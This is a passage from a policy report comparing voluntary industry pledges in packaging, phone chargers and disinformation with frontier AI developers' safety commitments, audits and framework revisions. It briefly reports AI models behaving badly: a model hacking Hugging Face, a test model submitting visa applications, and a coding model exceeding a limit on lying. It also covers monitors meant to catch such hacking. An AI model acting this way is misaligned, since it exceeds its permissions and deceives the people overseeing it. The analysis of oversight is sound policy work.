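| Water | 67.6 | 45.1 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Beer | 87.8 | 87.1 | 79.5 | 78.5 |
| Soft drinks | 49.7 | 30.1 | 22.0 | 22.2 |
| All, including alcoholic mixed drinks | 66.3 | 49.5 | 41.2 | 43.3 |

Refillables' share fell by more than 4 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2008, compared with a little over 2 points a year between 1997 and the last survey before the deposit, although that survey covered a somewhat different set of drinks. The trigger fired, but the deposit did not achieve its main aim. It may still have slowed the decline, since nobody knows how fast the share would have fallen without it.

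A deposit costs shoppers nothing if they return the container. It was meant to remove the advantage of single-use containers by making people carry them back to the shop like refillables. But Cayé and colleagues explain that single-use containers remained cheaper for the industry because they are lighter, take up less space and need no elaborate sorting. Groth (2008), in *A review of the German mandatory deposit for one-way drinks packaging*, doubted that the deposit could stabilise refillables and examined packaging taxes as an alternative. A tax could offset the lower cost of single-use containers because shoppers would not get it back.

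The deposit did much better at getting containers back. In 2023 Germans returned 98.7% of drinks bottles made of PET, the usual plastic, and recyclers processed 97.6%. It also sharply reduced can sales at first, but these began to recover in 2009.

An early review would have been misleading. In 2004 the share of refillables was slightly higher than in the last survey before the deposit, and the *Begründung zum Entwurf Dritte Verordnung zur Änderung der Verpackungsverordnung*, which gives the official reasons for the amendment, credits the deposit with stabilising them. But the share fell most steeply over the next four years.

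The same document concedes that before 2003, making the bottlers and sellers of each drink jointly responsible for the quota had not worked as intended, and that the deposit influenced the market far more than the threat had. This is the free-riding problem again. A supermarket chain that sells 1% of Germany's drinks, 72% of them in refillables, lowers the national refillable share by only 0.7 points if it switches entirely to cans, but it keeps all the savings. Adamski suspected that large bottlers and retailers were using cheap single-use packaging to drive out smaller producers, who had invested in refillables because they trusted the ordinance.

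The trigger was about to fire again in April 2005, this time for fruit juice. It would have put a deposit on juice cartons, although a study for the Federal Environment Agency had found in 2000 that cartons were not clearly worse for the environment than refillable glass. The rule had other odd results, such as a deposit on cans of cola but not on cans of rum and cola. The government's amendment therefore exempted cartons and replaced the trigger with a general deposit that did not depend on a quota.

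The amendment also set a target of 80% for refillables and environmentally sound single-use packaging combined. It required a review by 2010, but missing the target had no automatic consequence. Since 2019 the target has been 70% for refillables alone. According to Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2023), an environmental campaign group, the industry was supposed to reach it by the end of 2021, and a parliamentary resolution of 2017 called for "further legal measures" if it did not. The share in 2023 was 34.3%, including drinks added to the deposit since 2022. Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2026) was still campaigning over the gap in April 2026. This shortfall of more than 35 percentage points has so far led mainly to argument, although a shortfall of less than one point led to a deposit under the old rule.

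### One charger for every phone

In 2009 phone makers used about 30 kinds of charger, which annoyed customers and created waste. Under pressure from the EU, 14 companies, including Apple, Samsung and Nokia, signed a voluntary agreement to adopt a common charger, Business Review reported. They chose the micro-USB connector for new models from 2011. But a maker could keep its own socket if an adaptor made the phone compatible, and Apple did.

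The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) credits the agreement with cutting the kinds of charger from 30 to three. (The Commission's internal note *Common charger* (2021) counts two, apparently because it treats the old and new USB connectors as one.) By either count, this was a large change and more than most voluntary commitments achieve. The agreement did much less to reduce the number of chargers sold, and only a handful of companies let customers buy a phone without one.

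The agreement may have succeeded partly because most phone makers had little to lose by keeping this promise. A small phone maker that adopts the common socket gains customers who already own the right charger. Apple was large enough to have its own market in cables and accessories, so it had less reason to switch. On this view, the agreement brought in the companies that were easy to persuade, and the adaptor clause let Apple, the harder case, keep its own socket.

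The companies extended the agreement twice before it expired in 2014. That same year, the EU adopted the Radio Equipment Directive, which gave the Commission the power to require phones to work with common chargers. The Commission therefore had a legal alternative just as the agreement ended, but it spent the next four years seeking another voluntary one.

The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2019) dates the new offer to 20 March 2018. Under that offer, a cable with a USB-C plug, the successor to micro-USB, at one end and the manufacturer's own plug at the other would have complied. Apple could have complied without changing its phones. The Commission had already found earlier drafts unsatisfactory, partly because they left out wireless charging and covered only smartphones. Some members of the European Parliament blamed "vetoes of strong market players".

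That December the European Commission (2018) suggested that its power under the 2014 directive could provide the legal basis for a common charger. By 2021 it was less sure, because the directive did not explicitly let it impose a single connector. An untested legal power may prove too weak, and firms that have read the law carefully may already know this.

In January 2020 Parliament called for action. The Commission planned to propose a law by the third quarter of 2020, then in early 2021, and did so on 23 September 2021. In its impact assessment, it blamed the pandemic for the delay. But in an internal note, it attributed the first postponement to having widened the plan to cover the sale of phones without chargers, which required more research.

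The result was Directive (EU) 2022/2380. Since 28 December 2024 it has required new phones, tablets, cameras and various other small devices sold in the EU to have a USB-C socket if they charge by cable, and since April 2026 it has also covered laptops. Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C in 2023, more than a year before the deadline. The rule first began to apply a decade after the first agreement ended and almost seven years after the rejected offer.

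The delay had one advantage. If the agreement had included an automatic trigger making its own standard compulsory in 2014, the law would have tied every phone to micro-USB shortly before a better connector arrived. Legislators could have amended the standard later, but only after noticing the problem and agreeing on a solution. Germany had the same difficulty with juice cartons, where its rule was based on old information.

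### A code that became stricter in stages

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a set of promises by online platforms and advertisers, for example to close fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent. In September 2020 the Commission published an assessment of the code's first year, which found that platforms applied the code unevenly across countries, key terms lacked common definitions, and there were too few indicators to measure whether the promises had any effect. The Commission treated these problems as reasons to revise the code while it prepared the Digital Services Act (DSA).

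The strengthened code of June 2022 contained 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, and each platform chose which to accept. Large platforms also agreed to report on their progress twice a year. These reports gave outsiders more to check, although the platforms wrote them themselves. *But did they really?*, an academic study of the first set, from early 2023, describes itself as the first comprehensive monitoring of the platforms' compliance. Later reviews include EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), which examined what Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok had reported for the first half of 2024.

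Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023, and nothing in the code could stop it. Leaving ended its promises but did not exempt it from the DSA, which from late August required it, like other very large platforms, to assess and reduce the risks its service posed to society. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and a failure to give researchers access to data. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes this as the Commission's first major fine under the act.

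On 1 July 2025 the code became a formal code of conduct under the DSA. Joining remains voluntary, but the Commission can take membership into account when it judges whether a platform has done enough about disinformation. Independent auditors must check each year whether very large platforms keep the commitments they have accepted. A platform with a poor result has one month to explain how it will act on the auditors' recommendations or why it will not.

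Before the change took effect, the platforms cut their commitments by 31%, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. The cuts affected fact-checking, the transparency of political advertising and support for researchers. Every platform dropped Commitment 27, on giving researchers access to data.

Some of this may be harmless. The DSA has its own rules on researchers' access, which Democracy Reporting International has used to sue X. A platform may also have dropped promises it was not keeping. Suppose it had accepted 100 measures and was keeping 60. If it drops 31 that it was not keeping, and the threat of an audit makes it keep 65 of the remaining 69, the public is better off, though the code looks weaker. But if it had been keeping 20 of the 31 and now stops, the public loses those 20. Even if audits make the platform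 keep all 69 remaining measures, the public gains 29, and the 20 it lost may have mattered more.

The commitments that platforms dropped probably mattered, because platforms had reason to give up the ones that would be most expensive or embarrassing to fail. Access for researchers was also one of the few ways outsiders could check the platforms' other claims.

The new system produced its first evidence in March 2026, when the signatories published reports covering July to December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) and CADE's *Platforms publish first disinformation reports under DSA-aligned code*. The platforms wrote these reports too. The wider DSA audits are more independent, although the platforms pay for them. Compact reported that the second annual round covered 23 services and found problems with transparency and user protection.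 KPMG (2026) compared such audits and observed that results were steadily improving but platforms still struggled with content moderation and transparency reporting.

These results provide little evidence about disinformation. The second round covered 2024 and 2025, mostly before the code became subject to audit, and its general findings cannot be used to judge the code. A fair test would compare the audits of the remaining commitments with what the platforms did about the same matters before July 2025, and would also check what happened to the measures they dropped.

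### Who decides, and how firms can avoid it

The three arrangements gave firms different opportunities to avoid or delay binding rules.

| | German deposit | Phone chargers | Disinformation code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The ordinance fixes the consequence, but the government publishes the figures | The Commission proposes a law; Parliament and the Council adopt it | The Commission assesses and recognises the code; platforms choose their commitments |
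| On what evidence | Two market surveys, measured against 72% | Studies, consumer surveys and the Commission's view of the industry's offer | Platforms' reports and outside assessments, with yearly audits since 2025 |
| How long it took | Five years from the end of 1997 to the deposit | Ten years from expiry to the law's application | Almost five years from the 2020 assessment to binding audits |
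| How firms could delay or leave | Sue to stop publication, lobby for a new pledge, fail to prepare; leaving was impossible | Use the adaptor clause, then offer a weak renewal | Leave the code, or drop commitments before the audits begin |

The times are only roughly comparable, because there is no agreed date on which the charger agreement failed and the audits cover only the commitments platforms still make. Even so, the automatic trigger was not clearly faster than the staged code. About two years of the German delay could have been avoided if the ordinance had set a firm date for publishing the follow-up survey, or had let an independent statistical office publish it. The firms could still have sued, but they would have had less opportunity to delay the deposit by delaying the survey's publication.

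Automatic publication would not have made the deposit protect refillables any better. The remedy was twelve years old when it took effect, and by 2003 the threat of it had already stopped working. A trigger for AI developers would be even more likely to impose an outdated remedy, unless it fixed only the date and the evidence and left the rules open. It could, for example, require the government to propose a law by a set date after a confirmed shortfall, with a simple default rule that applies if the legislature does nothing. Firms would then gain less from delay, because they would face a rule even if the legislature stalled.

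## What frontier AI developers have promised and what they have done

Since 2023, frontier AI developers have signed four main sets of safety pledges, three at the request of governments and one at the invitation of King Charles III. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all four. None of the pledges appears to contain a trigger like the one in Germany's packaging rules.

| Pledge | Companies | Dates for action or review | Consequence of a breach |
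|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | None | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Safety framework due by February 2025 | None |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | 6 | None at first; since December, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None announced |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | At least 5 | None reported | Unclear |

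### Eight commitments to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the promises and scores all sixteen companies on them.

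The companies made eight commitments. They promised to attack their own models to find dangers and to have outsiders do the same, a practice known as red-teaming. They would share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

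The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of what a new model had to beat. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. If Cohere had built a model more powerful than its previous best but less powerful than GPT-4, only the September version would have covered it.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. A law would therefore end these commitments, whereas the European car makers faced a law if they failed to keep theirs. The White House said it would "take decisive action to keep Americans safe", but did not specify what action or when. It set no date for a review and created no way to monitor the companies. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the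 commitments.

### Frameworks promised in Seoul

The second set of commitments came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by the South Korean and British governments. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

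This pledge required companies to publish a framework by a set date, so anyone could check whether they had. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by late 2025, months after the deadline. xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It said it would publish a final version within three months, but took six.

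Any frameworks appearing since then are weaker evidence that the pledge works, because SB 53 now requires the largest developers to have them, and companies that sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI must give theirs to the EU's AI Office.

### What the Joint Commitment provides

By September 2026, the industry was under more pressure. A rogue OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and several leading developers had called for a slower pace. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 and 2024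 commitments, did not sign this one.

The text requires "four layers of controls and audits", which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
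2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The phrase "as intended" limits the audit to whether the company kept its promise, leaving out whether the promise was good enough. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch half of a model's attempts to break into other systems, and it does catch half. The auditor can truthfully report that the monitor works as intended, although it misses the other half.

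The accord's only statement on legislation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Unlike the European Commission's warning to the car makers, this statement sets no date or condition and doesn't require anyone to make a decision.

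Trump called the accord "morally binding", but on the same day he promised that the government would neither limit AI development nor support calls for guardrails. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. It describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes and on which Congress was at an impasse. The threat of law was so weak that the companies had little reason to accept burdensome commitments, but signing may have helped their reputation, since the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI.

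### A task force and its deadlines

The government followed up in October, when Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). An incident at Anthropic prompted the task force's first "action". A State Department spokesman said that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the task force had told developers to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

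In early December, the six companies and the task force agreed on deadlines, which the accord had lacked. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

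These dates are an improvement, because by February outsiders should be able to find out which companies have hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the deadlines is also odd, since companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any standards to audit. If the auditors help write the standards in the meantime, they will be less independent when they judge them.

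LaCasse says in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The companies may still have more reason to comply than they did in September. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, and if that has made a federal law more likely, its supporters could use a broken promise to argue for it.

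### How people received the accord

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was also fairly positive. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who signed it, told reporters it was "a start".

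Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected such incidents to have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the harm from unsafe decisions. Han and colleagues left this harm to outsiders out of their model of the race. Other critics objected to the accord's vague language.

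Around the same time, the Federation of American Scientists gave a more general warning in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* against treating soft law, meaning commitments without legal force, as a permanent solution. It predicted that doing so would lead to a decade of promises with no enforceable accountability. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts, also made a more general argument in *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI developers.

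Narayanan's point about flexibility is a good argument against writing particular technical tests into law, since a law could easily have locked in the wrong ones, as an early EU law on chargers would have locked in micro-USB. It is a weaker argument against compulsory audits, because a company that must admit an auditor can still change its methods whenever it likes. Trump gave a different reason for relying on the companies, saying it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. If he is right, external auditors will face the same difficulty in carrying out the audits he had just signed up to.

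### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge is the least specific. King Charles invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and about two months of negotiations followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The main aims of the ten principles are to protect the environment and make sure that AI serves people. Developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. The King said the talks had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

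LaCasse reported that it was unclear how binding the principles were. What would count as a breach is also unclear. Almost any developer could claim to be prudent, and a critic would have no agreed standard for disputing the claim. The principles may still influence what companies consider normal, but an outsider would struggle to detect this influence.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

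Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models or ran a programme to detect insider threats. They searched the documents each of the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024, both by hand and with a language model. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

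The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple worst, with 13%, though Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. That commitment had three indicators, so the sixteen companies could have earned 48 points in total. They earned eight, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The zero scores would be alarming if they meant that the other eleven companies had left their weights unprotected, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

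But a zero means only that the researchers did not find enough evidence in the company's own publications. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. It might have told the government in confidence, or put the information somewhere hard to find on its website. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

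The companies' silence about how they protect their weights can explain only part of the result. Even if all sixteen had protected their weights perfectly, the overall average would rise only to a little over 60%. Some of the remaining zeros may also reflect work that companies did but didn't disclose. But many are in areas where companies have no security reason to hide their work, such as climate change and worker training. A company that doesn't report publicly has also broken its commitment to do so.

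The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers relied on what companies wrote about themselves. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. The reported conduct came later, so it does not contradict a score based on documents up to 2024, but it shows that such a score is a poor guide to what a company will do under pressure.

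### What the safety frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed what companies promised rather than what they did. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers calculated that a company matching the highest score achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal without inventing new practices. The table shows the results for each of the four parts of the assessment.

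| Part of the framework | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards against the risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis: measuring the risks and setting limits | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, where the companies have the least excuse because banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described anything close to a chief risk officer in detail. Analysis is a harder problem, and even the combined best practices score only 39% on it, probably in part because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks well.

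No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept. A company could, for example, set a limit that outsiders could check, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The frameworks mostly use words such as "severe" and "acceptable", whose meaning the company can decide later. Most also say that the company "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so they can lower their standards when a competitor does without breaking their commitments. For loss of control, most frameworks describe research the company hopes to do rather than safeguards it will use.

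Anthropic's score of 34% reflects how well its written framework meets SaferAI's criteria, not the share of its risks that it manages. SaferAI's own researchers had proposed the approach behind those criteria, and other experts might choose or weight them differently. Companies may also do more or less than they write down. Still, the low scores show that outsiders have little to hold the companies to. For example, a company that writes only that it may consider a pause keeps its word whether or not it pauses.

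### Did the pledges change anything?

Neither study shows that a pledge made companies behave differently. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the pledge and none for companies that did not sign. Their automated search looked for actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so a company could get credit for things it was already doing. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, but they were mostly the leading developers, which had more models to test and more to report.

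The researchers suggested that companies signing future pledges publish, six months later, what they had done to keep each commitment. This would help show what each company had changed. The report would still be the company's own account, but a false statement about a specific change is easier to expose than a vague claim to be responsible.

There is better evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit, so the pledge cannot have produced those three. The other nine came later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit, which is hard to explain without the deadline. Some of these companies might have published a framework eventually anyway, since laws were coming in Europe and under discussion in California,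 but the pledge very probably led several of them to publish sooner.

However, getting companies to publish a document is a modest effect. Anthropic, which had a framework before companies were asked for one in Seoul, scored highest, and Cohere, which published one only afterwards, scored lowest. Two companies are weak evidence, but this is what we would expect if a deadline makes reluctant companies publish a framework but not a demanding one.

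It is too early to judge the Joint Commitment, and its effect will be hard to isolate. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously promised them. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the signing. If it had done so a week later, the halt could have been mistaken for a result of the accord.

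The accord asks for internal checks that most frameworks lacked in 2025, so its effect could be tested well. Someone could score the six signatories again in 2027 on internal audit, external audit and board oversight, and compare them with Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign. If the signatories improved much more, the accord would be a plausible cause. If all eight companies improved equally, the cause would more likely be SB 53, the European rules or the reaction to the hacking incidents. With only eight companies, the result would be suggestive at best, but nobody has yet produced even that much evidence for the 2023 commitments.

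## Who reviews the promises and what revision has done to them

A frontier developer can rewrite its safety framework at any time, and it largely decides how much to tell the public about the changes. In *Silent Revision*, published in September 2026, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute examined how developers had used this freedom. Zhu collected 43 versions of frameworks from the twelve developers that have published one. Seven of them had issued more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions containing 710 commitments.

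In the study, a commitment is any statement of what the company will do, intends to do or may do. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, the condition that triggers it, who has to act, how firm the duty is, what the company discloses, or what it does about a bad result.

### Most changes weakened a promise

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. But the developers also added 173 commitments, so the 75% does not mean that the frameworks became weaker overall. If every addition counts as an improvement, the developers strengthened their frameworks about 250 times and weakened them 230 times. These totals cannot show whether the frameworks became stronger or weaker overall, because a new sentence about what a company may do counts as much as a lost promise to stop training.

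Google DeepMind's framework, for example, has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model crossed this threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, and compares progress with "historical rates". A model that could double the pace of research but has not yet done so no longer crosses the threshold. Even a model that has doubled the 2020–2024 pace may not cross it if progress has sped up since 2024, because DeepMind can include those faster years in the historical rates.

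DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of such thresholds. Readers could tell that the definitions had changed, but not that this one had become looser. Zhu calls a change like this partially announced. It counts as silent under the study's strict measure, which requires the company itself to say that the commitment changed and in which direction. The lenient measure requires only that the company mention the general subject.

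Silent changes made up 64% of material changes under the strict measure and 30% under the lenient one. Both figures exclude xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings under the strict measure (70% against 52%), but only slightly more often under the lenient one (33% against 30%). So companies mentioned the subject of a weakened promise about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make clear whether the promise had become weaker or stronger. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may be more enthusiastic about the new measures.

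Three revisions did not fit the general pattern of weakening. In its 2026 revision, Meta weakened 11 of the 24 commitments it changed and added 57 new ones. One of the 11 changed the prescribed response for models that reach its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta stated this plainly in its list of changes. DeepMind weakened six commitments in version 3.1 and strengthened ten. Its account identified eight of the ten it strengthened and none of the six it weakened, so even a revision that mostly improved a framework could leave readers with too favourable a picture. The third was an xAI revision that made only four changes to existing commitments.

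xAI's next revision, in June 2026, removed the limit on lying that its coding model had exceeded the year before. The company now promises to judge whether each risk is acceptable, without giving a number.

The study has some weaknesses. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and the repeat runs to check it, and their results agreed much better on whether a promise had become weaker than on whether the company had announced it. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how generously one reads a vague announcement. Counting changed sections of a document instead of single commitments also lowers the strict rate, to 49%.

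Comparing texts also cannot show what companies do, but outsiders who want to hold a company to its commitments need to know which version applies. For example, SaferAI scored twelve frameworks in late 2025, and several of the companies have since replaced theirs.

### A duty to list every change

California and the EU already require developers to explain changes to their frameworks, but a general explanation can satisfy that requirement without identifying most of the changes. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens their commitments, in a form that readers can check against the text.

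Longer explanations can still leave most changes unidentified. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its framework ran to more than 14,000 words but, by the strict measure, left 58 of 86 material changes unidentified. OpenAI's account of its revision used fewer than 2,000 words and did slightly better, leaving 24 of 42 unidentified. OpenAI listed twelve separate changes, while Anthropic mostly described themes.

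A redline is a copy of a document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced one of those revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the two written summaries published with it did not identify two of them. But a redline also marks every corrected date and moved comma, so readers have to work out for themselves which edits matter.

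Producing a redline takes a company almost no work. A list of material changes is harder, because the company has to decide which changes qualify and admit which ones weaken its promises. Some companies would surely leave out changes they considered minor but their critics did not. If the law required both documents, readers could use the redline to find changes missing from the list.

Outsiders can also make their own redlines if they have both versions. Zhu found nine cases, two of them material, in which a developer changed the text of a file without giving it a new version number or address. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate document on how it complies with the law, so nobody outside the company can check its list of changes to that document. A duty to keep every dated version public would be simpler than Zhu's proposal and harder to evade, because nobody would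 need to agree on what "material" means.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. The policy called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined.

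The table shows what Anthropic promised to do if its safeguards fell behind its models, using the clauses that Zhu traced.

| Version | Promise | Did Anthropic announce the change? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay the release of new models | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "Act promptly" to reduce the risk to acceptable levels; the chief executive and one other officer may approve interim measures that give the same assurance | No |
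| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay development and release as needed, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead | Yes |

Anthropic's critics have concentrated on version 3.0, but Anthropic had dropped its broadest promise to pause sixteen months earlier, without announcing it. A narrower promise survived until 2026. Under version 2.2, if a model in training turned out to need ASL-3 security, Anthropic had to pause training until that security was in place, even if a competitor was two months behind. The clause that replaced this promise applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop such a model. With a competitor two months behind, Anthropic could probably continue training.

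The new promise therefore applies when a delay would hurt Anthropic least. It does not require a delay in a close race, when a company is most tempted to skimp on safety. It also lets Anthropic continue when it is unsure what its competitors are about to do, and a company seldom has clear evidence of that.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons when it announced version 3.0. It had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous. Better evidence, such as a long laboratory trial, took so long to gather that more powerful models were available by the time it was ready. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time the required safeguards became too difficult for one company, but the political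 climate had turned against regulation. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

These are good reasons not to promise to reach the highest level of security alone. They are less convincing reasons to drop a promise to pause, because a company can stop training a model without anyone's help. If it cannot tell whether the model is dangerous, the cautious policy is to wait. Anthropic says it has been cautious in unclear cases so far by applying the stricter safeguards.

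Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that Anthropic's new policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in October 2026. He wants other developers to copy Anthropic's safety practices, and he argued that they are under far more pressure to do so when Anthropic is at the frontier. By that argument, falling behind would reduce Anthropic's influence on them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange and summarizes Amodei as defending the change as necessary flexibility.

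If Amodei is right about the value of staying ahead, the original promise to pause was a mistake, and Anthropic was unlikely to keep it once doing so became expensive. If he is wrong, the company gave up its most valuable commitment shortly before it might have mattered. By 2026 Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards in place, so the next test would have come at the higher levels. It said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching them. The European car makers also met an easy early milestone and fell short at the harder stage. Their failure led to a law, whereas Anthropic loosened its promise partly because no law had been passed.

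Amodei also listed things Anthropic had done for safety that hurt its business, including its strict biological filters and the delayed release of its Mythos model. Anthropic delayed Mythos after version 3.0, so it can evidently hold back a model without the old promise. But outsiders cannot count on a company to repeat a decision it was free not to make. Mowshowitz also thought that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several of these cases.

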